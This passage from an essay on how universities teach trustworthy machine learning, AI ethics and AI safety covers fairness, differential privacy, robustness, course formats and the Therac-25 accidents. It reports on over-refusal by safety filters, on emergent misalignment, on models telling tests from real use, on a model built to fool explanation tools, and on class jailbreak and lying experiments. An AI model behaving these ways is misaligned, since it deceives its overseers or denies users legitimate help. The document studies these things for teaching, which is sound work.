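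The tool predicts arrests, which depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. If the county sends twice as many patrols to the north, some of the difference between 500 and 200 comes from policing. The table can't show this, and an audit that treats arrests as a true record of what people did will miss it.

Group rates are only one way to define fairness. In Columbia University's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI*, Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, who teaches W4710, describes the question that divides her students most. Should an employer hire women and men at equal rates, or treat similar applicants alike whatever their group? Students tend to assume that these are the same thing until they find a case where they conflict. Bun gives a class to the second idea, *individual fairness*, which requires a model to give similar people similar results. The definition is exact once somebody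 has supplied a measure of how similar two people are, and supplying one is most of the moral work. (Is a year off to care for a parent the same as a year off to travel?)

Students also learn how to repair unfair models. Salleb-Aouissi worked on a model to predict complications of pregnancy, such as premature birth. Most of the patients were white and about a quarter were African American, and the model performed worse for the African American patients. Her team used post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model itself. One common form sets a separate cut-off for each group. A lower cut-off finds more of the women at risk but also frightens more women who are fine. That trade-off is probably acceptable in a maternity clinic but not in a court.

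### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

A fairness audit can run on any finished model, but a privacy guarantee has to cover everything an attacker might learn later, including from data that doesn't exist yet. Bun therefore starts his privacy unit with attacks. One reading shows that researchers could get a language model to output names and phone numbers from its training data.

The definition comes next. Take two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A randomized procedure is *ε-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

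P(output from the first database is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from the second database is in S)

Epsilon (ε) caps how much one person's data can change the output anyone sees, and a smaller epsilon means a stricter cap. If an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a man named Dana is in a clinic's database, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest the attacker's 50% suspicion can go |
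|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee of differential privacy still holds mathematically but gives almost no protection in practice, so a company that advertises it without stating its epsilon tells its customers very little about how well their data is protected.

The simplest differentially private procedure is older than the definition of differential privacy. A teacher wants to know how many of 1,000 students have cheated. Each student secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the student flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A student who cheated says yes with probability ¾, and one who didn't says yes with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about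 1.1. Any one student can blame a yes on the coin. But if 350 students say yes, the teacher can estimate that about 200 cheated, because the expected share of yes answers is 25 percent plus half the share of students who cheated.

The standard method of differential privacy for counts in a database adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, a published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a hospital's count of 4,000 diabetic patients but makes a count of 12 patients with another disease nearly useless. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy most for small groups, which are often the groups that a fairness audit is meant to protect. The ε values of separate queries also add up, so ten queries at 0.1 can weaken privacy as much as one query at 1, and someone has to decide who may run which queries.

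Differential privacy also guarantees less than many people mean by privacy. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. This doesn't violate differential privacy, because the smoker's own record made no difference to the finding. Students in Washington's CSE 480, who learn about privacy mainly as a problem of inference, would rightly say that the definition misses this harm.

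A course can teach both views side by side. In fall 2025, students in UMass Amherst's *CS 690* had assignments on differential privacy, extracting personal information, and *contextual integrity*, in that order. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to an employer, and adding noise to the data, as differential privacy does, would not make sharing it with the employer acceptable.

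### Robustness and the worst case

Students learn the difference between ordinary and hostile testing when they study robustness. Suppose an image classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. One photograph scores 2, and then every pixel is changed by 0.01, too little for a person to notice. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.05. If an attacker chooses each change to lower the score, the changes add up, and the score falls by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, about a hundred times as much. The total is then −3, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

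This classifier would have appeared safe in tests that used only random noise. Courses therefore define robustness by the worst change within some limit. The standard training method follows this definition by searching at each step for the small change to an image that most increases the model's error, then adjusting the model to classify the altered image correctly. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

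According to the University of Pennsylvania schedule, Osbert Bastani and Rajeev Alur's students went from attacks to robust training to formal verification, which means proving that no change to an input within a set limit can fool the model. The next lecture covered jailbreaks, and the course then turned to changes in the data that no attacker causes. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs differs from the one the model trained on. Under *label shift*, the outcomes become more or less common, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before.

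A teacher can return to the county court example to explain label shift. Suppose the designers built their tool on northern defendants, and the court then adopts it in the south. If the tool scores southerners whom police rearrest the same way as northerners whom police rearrest, and the same holds for those not rearrested, recall stays at 60 percent and the false positive rate at 15. Precision falls from 80 percent to 50 because police rearrest a smaller share of defendants in the south. These figures are the bottom row of the fairness table. An engineer would call the drop in precision a robustness problem, and a southerner flagged by the tool would call it unfair. Research that connects ethics and safety has neglected robustness, but a student who can fill in that table already understands how robustness relates to fairness.

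### Explanation

Explaining a model can mean explaining a decision to the person it affects or working out what happens inside a network, which are rather different skills. A *counterfactual explanation* does the first by giving the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "with $3,000 more income, the bank would have approved your loan". Safety researchers care about the second because a system's outputs may not show what it is doing. Bun's course covers both, with five classes mostly on explaining decisions and four on the insides of networks, including *activation steering*, which changes a language model's behavior by adding numbers to its internal signals as it runs.

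Explanation is the hardest of the five units to measure. A common test is *fidelity*, or how often a simple stand-in model gives the same answer as the complicated model it is supposed to explain. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that two popular explanation tools can be fooled. The tools work by feeding a model many altered versions of a person's record and recording its answers. The altered records look slightly unnatural, so Slack's team built a model that could detect them. It based its decisions on race for real records but on a harmless feature for the altered ones, which led the tools to report the harmless feature as the reason. One of the team's tests used COMPAS data, so a student who has audited a risk score can then try faking such an audit.

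### What carries over to alignment

Alignment usually comes late in the term. Bun gives one class to reinforcement learning from human feedback and one to *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained a language model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class.

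Much of the earlier material still applies to chatbots. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests is a classifier, so it has a precision and a recall. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and the filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the rest, it refuses 90 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones. About eleven of every twelve refusals are then mistakes. The mistakes also won't fall evenly across users, because nurses ask about overdoses and security staff ask about malware. The safety filter therefore raises the question of which groups it treats badly.

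Worst-case testing also carries over to language models. Students in CS 690 read about an attack that automatically searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, much as an attacker searches for the worst change to a photograph. With photographs, researchers can limit the change to each pixel to 0.01 and prove results within that limit, but an attacker can send a chatbot any text, so there is no similarly small set of inputs to prove anything about.

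Students of fairness have also already seen a metric fail once someone optimizes for it. A firm that must interview women and men at the same rate can meet the target by choosing the men carefully and the women at random. When the women do worse in their interviews, the firm has an excuse to stop interviewing them at the same rate. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a version of this trick in the 2012 paper on individual fairness that Bun assigns. A chatbot that learns to please its raters instead of helping them fails in the same way, except that nobody planned it.

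Fairness audits and differential privacy carry over less well to AI safety. A fairness audit starts from a fixed decision, a list of groups and a recorded outcome, and differential privacy starts from a record. The instruction "do what the user would want" has no such starting point, because nobody can list in advance everything that an assistant with access to email and a bank account should avoid. Still, fairness researchers have struggled with badly specified goals for years, under another name. Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity that nobody knows how to write down, and COMPAS's designers had to settle for arrests as a stand-in for crime.

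The larger difference is that a language model may behave differently because somebody is testing it. A loan model gives the same answer to the same numbers whoever sends them, so a test is a fair sample of its behavior. If 3,000 tests drawn from ordinary use find no failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That reasoning fails if the system can tell tests from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not yet as well as people. Slack's two-faced model is the closest example in the older material and would be a good way to introduce the problem, but Slack's team built the trick on purpose and knew where to look for it. Alignment researchers have to consider that training might produce something similar by accident.

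### Whether these courses join the two traditions

The syllabi only partly support the claim, sometimes made, that trustworthy machine learning is where AI ethics and AI safety meet. Based on the topics they list, the University of Pennsylvania's course and Columbia's share only one unit, explanation. The Penn course description includes the question of how to make a system decide "in a fair and ethical manner", but the course's topic list has no unit on fairness.

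A course that teaches "alignment" can also still deal mostly with the AI ethics tradition's concerns about language models. In Alex Gittens's seminar at RPI, a language model is well aligned when it follows human norms, and students consider how to measure whether it avoids biased, toxic, illegal or privacy-violating content. An alignment researcher would recognize the training methods but might find no discussion of what a very capable system does when its goals are slightly wrong.

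When Salleb-Aouissi's students at Columbia asked whether AI would become sentient or escape human control, she told them, "The harm is happening right now," and turned to hiring, lending and facial recognition. In that class, at least, she put the concerns of tech ethics, the older tradition, ahead of the main question in AI safety, though she does think that robustness and safety problems are growing as systems act more independently.

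UMass Amherst's course on trustworthy and responsible AI has changed its focus substantially while keeping nearly the same name. The older description, *COMPSCI 690F Trustworthy & Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, covers fairness, cause and effect, explanation and the law. *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI (formerly CS 690F)* (2026) describes the course as Eugene Bagdasarian teaches it in fall 2026, with a focus on attacks and on the guarantees that current research can and cannot offer. This version assumes that students have already taken a security class, and its description still includes societal and environmental risks.

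Maryland's course comes closest to combining ethics and safety, at least on paper, since it lists fairness, values alignment and AI safety together and draws on psychology and philosophy. *Educating the Next Generation of Ethical AI Practitioners* describes a Georgia Tech course that instead combines AI privacy engineering with professional ethics. The course is built around the ACM's general ethical principles, so students work from a professional code as well as doing technical projects. Its designers reviewed AI courses at more than 40 universities and believe theirs is the first of its kind in the United States.

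None of the five courses in the table lists professional codes or catastrophic risk as a topic. The techniques they share are still useful, because a graduate who can run a worst-case test and interpret an epsilon can follow papers from both research fields. It is an open question whether she also reasons better about either kind of harm. Alvarez (2025) concludes in *Safety, AI Ethics, and Education*, a dissertation on training for responsible AI, that researchers still have to find out which teaching methods work best.

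### Scoring syllabi for justice

Andrews and colleagues found that "justice" seldom appears in 24 syllabi from fairness and ethics courses. They also tried to measure justice in courses, defining it as giving people what they need to remove the particular barriers they face. Seven people met weekly for ten weeks to write a rubric of 20 criteria, each scored from 0 ("not evident") to 3 ("fully evident"). Some criteria cover content, such as whether the course discusses harms and ways to reduce bias. Others cover teaching, such as whose perspectives the readings present and whether students with poor sight or hearing can use the materials.

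A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored every syllabus four times, prompted to act in turn as a course instructor, a department chair, an evaluator from inside the university and an evaluator from outside. Scores from the instructor and internal evaluator roles were similar and fairly generous. The chair role produced markedly lower scores, especially on accessibility and range of perspectives, and scores from the external evaluator role usually fell in between. Graduate syllabi scored higher than undergraduate ones on most criteria. The syllabi scored well on neutral language and variety in assignments, but badly on clear course goals.

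Andrews and colleagues suggest that people who teach may notice justice-oriented practices more readily than administrators. Their data can't support this, because no instructor or chair scored anything for the comparison. One model played all four roles from nearly identical instructions, so the differences in scores show what the model associates with the words "department chair". Scores from a few real chairs would have tested the idea. The team warns that prompts and the model's biases shape the simulated views, and asks for more human oversight.

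Eight of the rubric's 20 criteria record administrative facts, including whether the university has a syllabus template, how long the course lasts, what the prerequisites are and whether the instructor has tenure. These criteria carry 24 of the 60 available points, so a syllabus can earn 40 percent of the maximum without mentioning justice. The prompt for finding themes also sorts fairness metrics into "equality", "equity" and "justice". It puts equal opportunity, which requires equal recall across groups, under equality, and equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, under equity, though equalized odds is just a stricter version of equal opportunity. Under justice it lists only "concepts that allow for justice".

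A careful team that cared about justice and had ten weeks to work on it still graded a good deal of paperwork. This is fair evidence for the long-standing complaint that trustworthy machine learning turns concerns like justice into paperwork.

### What measurement leaves out

One complaint about measurable properties such as fairness is that they always belong to a system somebody has already decided to build. In 2019 Os Keyes and two co-authors made this point in a satire in the manner of Swift. They imagined an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into nutritious slurry, then audited it until it was fair, accountable and transparent, even though it was still used to grind up old people. The same year, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described a more ordinary version of the mistake, which they called the solutionism trap, where engineers fail to notice that the best solution may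 not involve technology.

Course schedules give the critics some support. The textbook Bun uses for fairness, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, discusses in its second chapter when automated decision-making is legitimate. The Boston University schedule assigns the first chapter and many pages from the third chapter onward, but nothing from the second. The question may well come up anyway, because one class covers AI in government and students read and write about policy. But a unit on metrics can run for seven classes without requiring students to address it.

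Rediet Abebe and colleagues gave the best reply in a 2020 paper on what computing can contribute to social change. They granted that technical work can distract people from deeper reforms, but argued that it can also help those who want such reforms. Measurement can reveal a problem that officials deny, formal definitions force an institution to state its goals, and a proof can show that no technical fix exists. In "Machine Bias", for example, journalists used a false positive rate to challenge a company and the courts that were its customers. Chouldechova's theorem then showed that neither side could deliver a tool that was fair in every sense.

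The reply works for people who already want to challenge an institution, but a homework set that ends with a repaired model doesn't train anyone to do that. Teachers could change this with little effort by accepting "the court should not use this tool" as a full answer if the student argues for it from the numbers. They could also say less about the tool and ask students to find out what the court does with a flag. If a flagged defendant waits for trial in jail, the 75 northerners flagged by mistake have suffered a serious wrong. If the flag brings a job counselor and a bus pass, they have lost little, and the concern is instead the 200 people the tool missed.

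## Short ethics modules and selective safety electives

A teacher with a whole term can have students compute a false positive rate and then argue about whether the court should own the tool. Many computing students never take such a course, so some departments embed short ethics modules in other courses. Students who want to study AI safety often have to compete for a place in a small elective. Harvard University has both formats in one department.

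### A philosopher for one class

Computer scientist Barbara Grosz and philosopher Alison Simmons founded Embedded EthiCS at Harvard in 2017. The staff start with a course and look for a moral problem in the material. The November 2025 Harvard Gazette article *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* gives several examples. Students of natural language processing discussed what companies owe the public when they build chatbots, robotics students debated automation and jobs, and computer vision students examined deepfakes and how the same technology could help prove that footage is real.

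A course gets a module only if its professor agrees. In the early years, Grosz and Simmons had to persuade colleagues with full syllabi to add one, but since ChatGPT appeared, more professors have wanted modules than the program can supply. The program has also helped Stanford, the University of Toronto and others start their own.

Once a professor agrees, philosophers from the program's "teaching lab" help develop the material. The philosophers provide the argument, and the professor knows what the students can already do and where the ethical question comes up in practice. Together they usually produce one lecture for the term and a short assignment.

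The module in a systems security course shows why both kinds of knowledge matter. Students had to decide whether a company may booby-trap its own data with a bug that would destroy a hacker's mainframe. Somebody who knows security can point out that this is more than a question of self-defense, because attackers often work through computers they have hijacked and the bug might destroy a hospital's machine.

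Lattman's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a student's account from April 2023, describes a plainer module in CS 51, a programming course. About 50 of the nearly 200 enrolled students came. A doctoral student in philosophy spent the first 20 minutes on the word "responsible", distinguishing blame for past harm from a duty to prevent future harm and explaining how a third person's intervening actions can complicate both. The class then considered Facebook, which had let advertisers discriminate by race in housing ads, and Amazon, whose hiring algorithm had discriminated by sex. For homework, students wrote 400 words on what a software engineer should do if she can foresee that a design choice will cause harm.

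Lattman quickly wrote an answer, which was to avoid that design choice, but still did not know how to foresee a harm or what to say to a manager who wanted the harmful version. The complaint is fair. The philosophy was relevant, because Facebook could blame its advertisers for the discrimination, and students need the idea of an intervening person to judge that excuse. But the essay question was about what to do, which the lecture on blame did not cover. The ACM's code of ethics would have answered part of that question, since it gives advice on raising concerns through the proper channels.

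### Work that nobody grades

In *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, an October 2023 column, Wang found that few students disagreed with the program's aims but many thought the format pushed ethics to the side. One student skipped the module in a theoretical computer science course because nobody graded the assignment, and said many classmates did the same. Another wrote the CS 51 essay and never got a grade for it.

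Some students liked the modules, and others thought them too easy. Naomi Bashkansky, a member of the Harvard AI Safety Team, told Lattman that students often know the correct answer before the lecture starts. Two student journalists chose whom to quote, so the interviews can't show how common each view was. Attendance in CS 51, about one student in four, is harder to dismiss, although the lecture came two days after a midterm.

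Matthew Kopec, who directs the program, told Wang that its staff need help from computer science professors, who have limited time, to add the material to courses. The modular design exists largely to save resources. Kopec said that permanent posts in each department for people to teach joint courses on computing ethics would solve a lot of problems.

That explains why modules are thin better than it explains why they are ungraded. Marking 200 short essays at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, which the staff of a large programming course could probably absorb. Some Harvard courses have found less time-consuming ways to include ethics in assigned work. In CS 120, an algorithms course unrelated to Stanford's safety course of the same number, the homework included a problem on modeling ideas of fairness mathematically. In CS50, the very large introductory course, philosophers and teaching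 staff added short explanations and questions to the problem sets. For example, students who write a program to recover deleted files also describe a case in which recovering data would violate somebody's privacy, and how to do the work responsibly. Students can't miss this material by skipping class, but they also don't hear anyone disagree with them.

### One method at Northeastern

Since 2019, Northeastern University has run modules that share one method, *values analysis in design*. Students list the people who would use a technology and those it would affect indirectly, work out what each group has at stake, find where those interests conflict, and suggest technical or policy changes. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe and test the modules in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. Kopec, the lead author, later moved to Harvard.

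The module in Northeastern's introductory AI course takes two 100-minute sessions. In the first, students try the Moral Machine, the website about unavoidable crashes that Washington's students also use, and then analyze who has a stake in self-driving cars. Only 30 minutes are lecture. In the second, small groups trace where bias could enter real systems, such as facial recognition. For homework, each student analyzes one application, such as autonomous weapons or household robots, including the worst that could happen if it spread widely. The homework takes about an hour and is part of the next regular problem set. Computer science teaching assistants grade it with a rubric the philosopher wrote.

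A machine learning course has a different module that uses the same method. Students play an online game in which they design a hiring procedure, and check whether it is fair under two philosophical accounts. Fairness depends on who ends up with what under a *patterned* account, and on how the decision was made under a *procedural* one. If a firm hires ten people by drawing names from a hat and all ten are men, the procedure was fair but the pattern looks unfair. Students then consider whether there could be ethical reasons to reject a model that predicts perfectly.

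In fall 2021, Kopec and colleagues surveyed students in five courses before and after the modules, using a five-point scale of agreement. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both times.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design is value-laden at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
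| Designers need to engage with experts from other disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last row is a check, because a module in 2021 can't change how sure students were before college. It still rose by 0.08, as much as the second row and slightly more than the fourth. Only the first and third rows changed significantly more than the last row, so students probably did become more aware that design involves values and less inclined to treat the law as the final authority. But the statement in the first row uses the modules' own vocabulary, and there was no comparison group.

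Students also said that the modules had motivated them to deal with ethical concerns in their careers (4.03), and disagreed that the modules had improved their programming (2.58). Kopec and colleagues read the low score as a sign that students weren't just being nice. This is weak evidence, since a polite student might overstate her motivation and still not claim that an ethics module had improved her programming. The survey did not measure how well students reasoned or what they later built.

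The Northeastern team also disputed some advice from Harvard. In 2019 Grosz and colleagues had called it crucial for computer science professors to participate fully in designing modules and to be personally involved in the class, and had warned that a program needs money for postdocs. Northeastern had no postdocs teaching that term and consulted the professors very little, yet student attitudes still shifted. This is good evidence that a cheaper program can work. But the study didn't compare modules with and without professors' involvement, so it doesn't show that their involvement makes no difference, and a Harvard student told Wang that ethics felt part of the course only when professors had put in the work. A university that can't get the professors' time can at least assign homework that counts toward the grade, as Northeastern does.

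### Getting into CS 2881R

CS 2881R is a graduate course on AI safety that the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, first taught in fall 2025. He capped enrollment, partly to keep discussion possible and partly because experiments on AI models cost money. According to Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), students from Harvard or MIT had to submit "Homework Zero" by August 4, a month before the first class, to apply. The homework was to replicate a version of emergent misalignment, the finding by Betley and colleagues that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can start to behave badly in general. Barak refunded up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs and warned that submitting the homework did not guarantee a seat. The interest form was filled in by 274 people, and the class had 65 students.

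The formal prerequisites for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) are proofs, probability, information theory, basic machine learning, and enough Python to train a small neural network. Afterward, one student wrote that the course used no "real math", and another that a student needs strong mathematics to truly understand the readings.

The course required Homework Zero for entry again in 2026. The student note-takers in Barak (2026) include second- and third-year undergraduates and students in a joint engineering and business degree, so the course is less confined to graduate students than its course number suggests. The homework selects for students willing to do research before the course starts, whatever their year.

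### Experiments every Thursday

The class met for two and three-quarter hours a week in 2025. Students did the reading beforehand and discussed it online, then heard a lecture, often from a guest who worked at an AI company or a safety organization. At each meeting a few students presented a small experiment they had run on the day's topic.

For the first lecture, Barak planned to have students reverse Homework Zero by training a model on the answers of a well-behaved one, to see whether good behavior spreads too. For the second, they would start a model's instructions with "You are" and a famous name, and use reinforcement learning to find which of 10,000 names raised its test scores most. Later experiments pitted students who wrote jailbreaks against students who measured whether more reasoning helped a model resist them, or gave models impossible tasks to see whether they would lie. Barak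 reported in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, a post from the middle of the term, that the experiments were working well.

Students were graded on a mini-project and a final project. In the mini-project, they recreated a result from one of five published papers and added a small twist, such as a different model or dataset. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four, and every group produced a poster and a paper of five to ten pages in the style of a machine learning conference. Grading a replication is fairly quick, since the teacher can compare the student's graph with the published one. The twist makes it harder for students to complete the assignment just by running an AI coding tool on the paper's code. Barak encouraged students to use such tools and expected more ambitious work in return.

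The final projects in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) cover interpretability, alignment, robustness and governance. One group of four studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up its hidden traits. For example, a model trained only on lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls can develop the same preference. Two of the four, Jay Chooi and Atticus Wang, also wrote up the first lecture with a classmate, Siwek. In those notes, Chooi mentions helping to run Harvard's AI safety student team.

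Students rated the course highly in the official evaluation published by Harvard (2025), giving it an average overall score of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Of the 65 students, 44 responded to the evaluation and 35 gave an overall score. The weak point was feedback on student work, which scored 3.59, compared with 3.68 for the department. Several students also complained that the staff had announced projects and grading rules late. Students spent about five and a half hours a week on the course outside class. Of the 32 who rated its difficulty, 10 called it easy or very easy and 5 called it difficult.

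The scores partly reflect how students were selected. Barak's students had done a research assignment in August for a chance to attend, so they were likely to enjoy the course more than most classes would. One still wrote that it took current industry work on safety "as gospel" when much of that work was speculative, and wanted the whole class to debate it. The same student pointed out that nearly every session went on YouTube, which discourages controversy. Others, by contrast, wanted more technical lectures and fewer on social impact.

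Barak originally planned a wider course. In *Call for suggestions*, posted before the term, he listed bias and surveillance alongside misalignment and loss of control. Surveillance got half a session, shared with military uses, and bias had no session of its own. Still, one student who had arrived with an interest in bias, privacy and the environment said the course had clarified how technical research relates to these concerns.

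### Reach, depth and the students in between

A student in CS 2881R spent about 36 hours in class over the 13 meetings and, on average, about 71 hours outside it. Suppose another student takes eight courses with an ethics module in each, attends every 75-minute session and spends an hour on each assignment. She would spend 18 hours on ethics over her whole degree, about a sixth of the CS 2881R total. Those hours would cover eight topics, so she would start more or less from scratch each time unless the modules shared a method, as Northeastern's do.

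But the 107 hours go to students who already wanted them. Huzeyfe Demirtas, a philosopher in Embedded EthiCS, particularly wants to reach students who say things like "I'm just building a robot here". Students with that attitude are unlikely to spend part of the summer replicating a misalignment paper. If anyone reaches them, it will be through a course they have to take anyway, and only if they attend.

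Grades matter much less to students who choose a course. Groups in CS 2881R signed up nearly every week to run experiments for no credit, while in Harvard's ethics modules an ungraded assignment gave students a reason to skip. Late deadlines and vague rubrics irritated Barak's students but didn't put them off. They would probably go badly in a compulsory course of 200, so a department can't expect the same results from scaling up the elective.

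The formats also train different skills. Students in a module practice defending a judgment, often with little evidence to test it against, while students in the safety course learn to produce evidence but get fewer chances to argue about what a model ought to do. Bashkansky's complaint about the modules resembles the "gospel" complaint about CS 2881R, since both students had sat through classes where too little was in dispute.

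### Safety in a single class

Some safety teaching already takes the form of a module, such as Li's single class on alignment within a computer security course. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC)* (2026) includes an assignment for a natural language processing course, and an alignment exercise would fit well in a course like that. Kopec recommends modules because a university can add them without waiting to hire faculty or approve a new course. This argument applies at least as well to safety, where the 2025 readings included papers only weeks old.

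Emergent misalignment would make a good module for a machine learning class that has just learned to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on a narrow task. The teacher hands out two models' answers to ten harmless questions, and students guess which model was also trained on insecure code. They then do a values analysis of a case in which a small firm did the extra training on a large company's published model, and a customer followed the model's malicious advice. Students decide who should have tested for this and what they should have tested. The distinctions from the CS 51 lecture are useful here because the small firm is an intervening party, which complicates responsibility. For graded homework, students list the checks that the firm should run before release. The teacher should train the model once and share its answers, since 200 students at Homework Zero's $40 limit could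 cost $8,000.

Loss of control is harder to fit into one class. The argument has several steps, including why a capable system might pursue the wrong goal, why people might not notice, and why they might not be able to correct it afterward, and each step has serious critics. A teacher who covers all of this in 75 minutes will probably leave students either frightened or unimpressed. A class on a single step, such as how a test can miss bad behavior that appears only outside tests, works better.

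### Experiments for an ethics class

Ethics teachers can borrow more easily, because several of Barak's experiments need little more than a chatbot. Weichert's jailbreaking assignment led to rather thin policy proposals. Barak's session on model specifications suggests a better exercise, in which students tested whether models follow their companies' published rules across different subjects.

An ethics student could choose one published rule for a chatbot, such as one about medical advice, and write 20 requests that the rule should cover, including some where its meaning is unclear. She would predict how the chatbot should respond, record how it does respond, and have two classmates judge each answer separately. Where the classmates disagree, either the rule is vague or they have different values. Working out which would make a better essay topic than whether to cause foreseeable harm.

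She would also learn to be cautious about numbers. If the chatbot breaks the rule in 3 of 20 cases, the observed rate is 15 percent, but with so few cases the true rate for requests like hers could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. And because she picked awkward requests on purpose, the figure doesn't apply to ordinary users.

The experiment with impossible tasks is simpler still. Students ask a chatbot to summarize a report that doesn't exist and see whether it points this out or makes up a summary. They can then discuss what an engineer should do if she finds that her company's product makes up an answer one time in ten, and whether her answer would change if customers preferred the version that does this. In a course like Washington's CSE 480, either experiment could replace one day's reading.

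## Accidents and failures as teaching cases

When a chatbot makes up a summary in a class exercise, it does no harm, and the teacher more or less expects it. Accidents are harder to teach, but they include things an exercise leaves out, such as an ignored warning or a company deciding what to admit. A *teaching case* is an account of a real event that a class uses to practice judgment. Because everyone argues from the same facts, students can't avoid a hard choice by inventing an easier situation. The account traces how one thing led to another, and students look for points where somebody could have prevented the failure. A good case also pauses at a moment when a particular person had to act without knowing the outcome.

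Teachers use the term "case study" loosely. In *A Critical Review of Current Approaches and Practices in Computing Ethics Education*, Farquhar (2019) interviewed four teachers at three universities and found that they differed in why and how they used case studies, and even in what they meant by the term. In St. Olaf College's *Ethics in Computer Science* (2025), students analyze existing cases and then write an original one, with interactive parts for a wider audience.

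Safety courses seem to use cases less than ethics courses do. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) compare nine safety and ethics offerings and mention case discussions only for two ethics courses, at MIT and the University of Tokyo. In week four of their own seven-week safety course in Japan, teams of five or six students choose a "failure case", such as a model that confidently states falsehoods, and present the risk, some ways to test for it and one or two remedies. But these cases are types of fault, with no date and no person who has to make a decision.

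### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government corporation. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account of its accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine treated shallow tumors with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deep tumors, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out and weakened. The magnets, target and filter all sat on a turntable. The great danger was that the strong beam would come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

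An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this whatever the software did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One programmer had written that software, building on code from an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification.

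AECL installed eleven of the machines, and six known accidents followed.

| Date | Place | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Badly damaged hip; died of cancer that November | Blamed a switch, but could not make it fail |
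| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Striped burns, later skin grafts | Ruled out the machine and said there were apparently no similar injuries |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysis; died five months later | Suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Already terminally ill; died in April from complications of the overdose | Found a second software fault |

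A normal treatment was about 200 rads. Estimates for four of these patients run from 13,000 to 25,000.

In both Tyler accidents the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. By then the software had begun setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for changes only in the first part of that time. Her correction appeared on the screen and another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. In the March accident the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and reported that the patient had received too little radiation. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator could not see or hear him. She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the beam hit him a second time as he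 was getting up.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first because they typed too slowly. Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, worked out how to reproduce it with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done.

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. Operators could turn the turntable to a position where an ordinary light showed them where the beam would land. During setup, the software repeatedly tested a variable called Class3 and checked the turntable's position unless the value was zero. Each pass added one to Class3, but the variable was stored in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, and the full beam came on with no target in place. AECL fixed this by giving Class3 a fixed value instead of adding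 to it.

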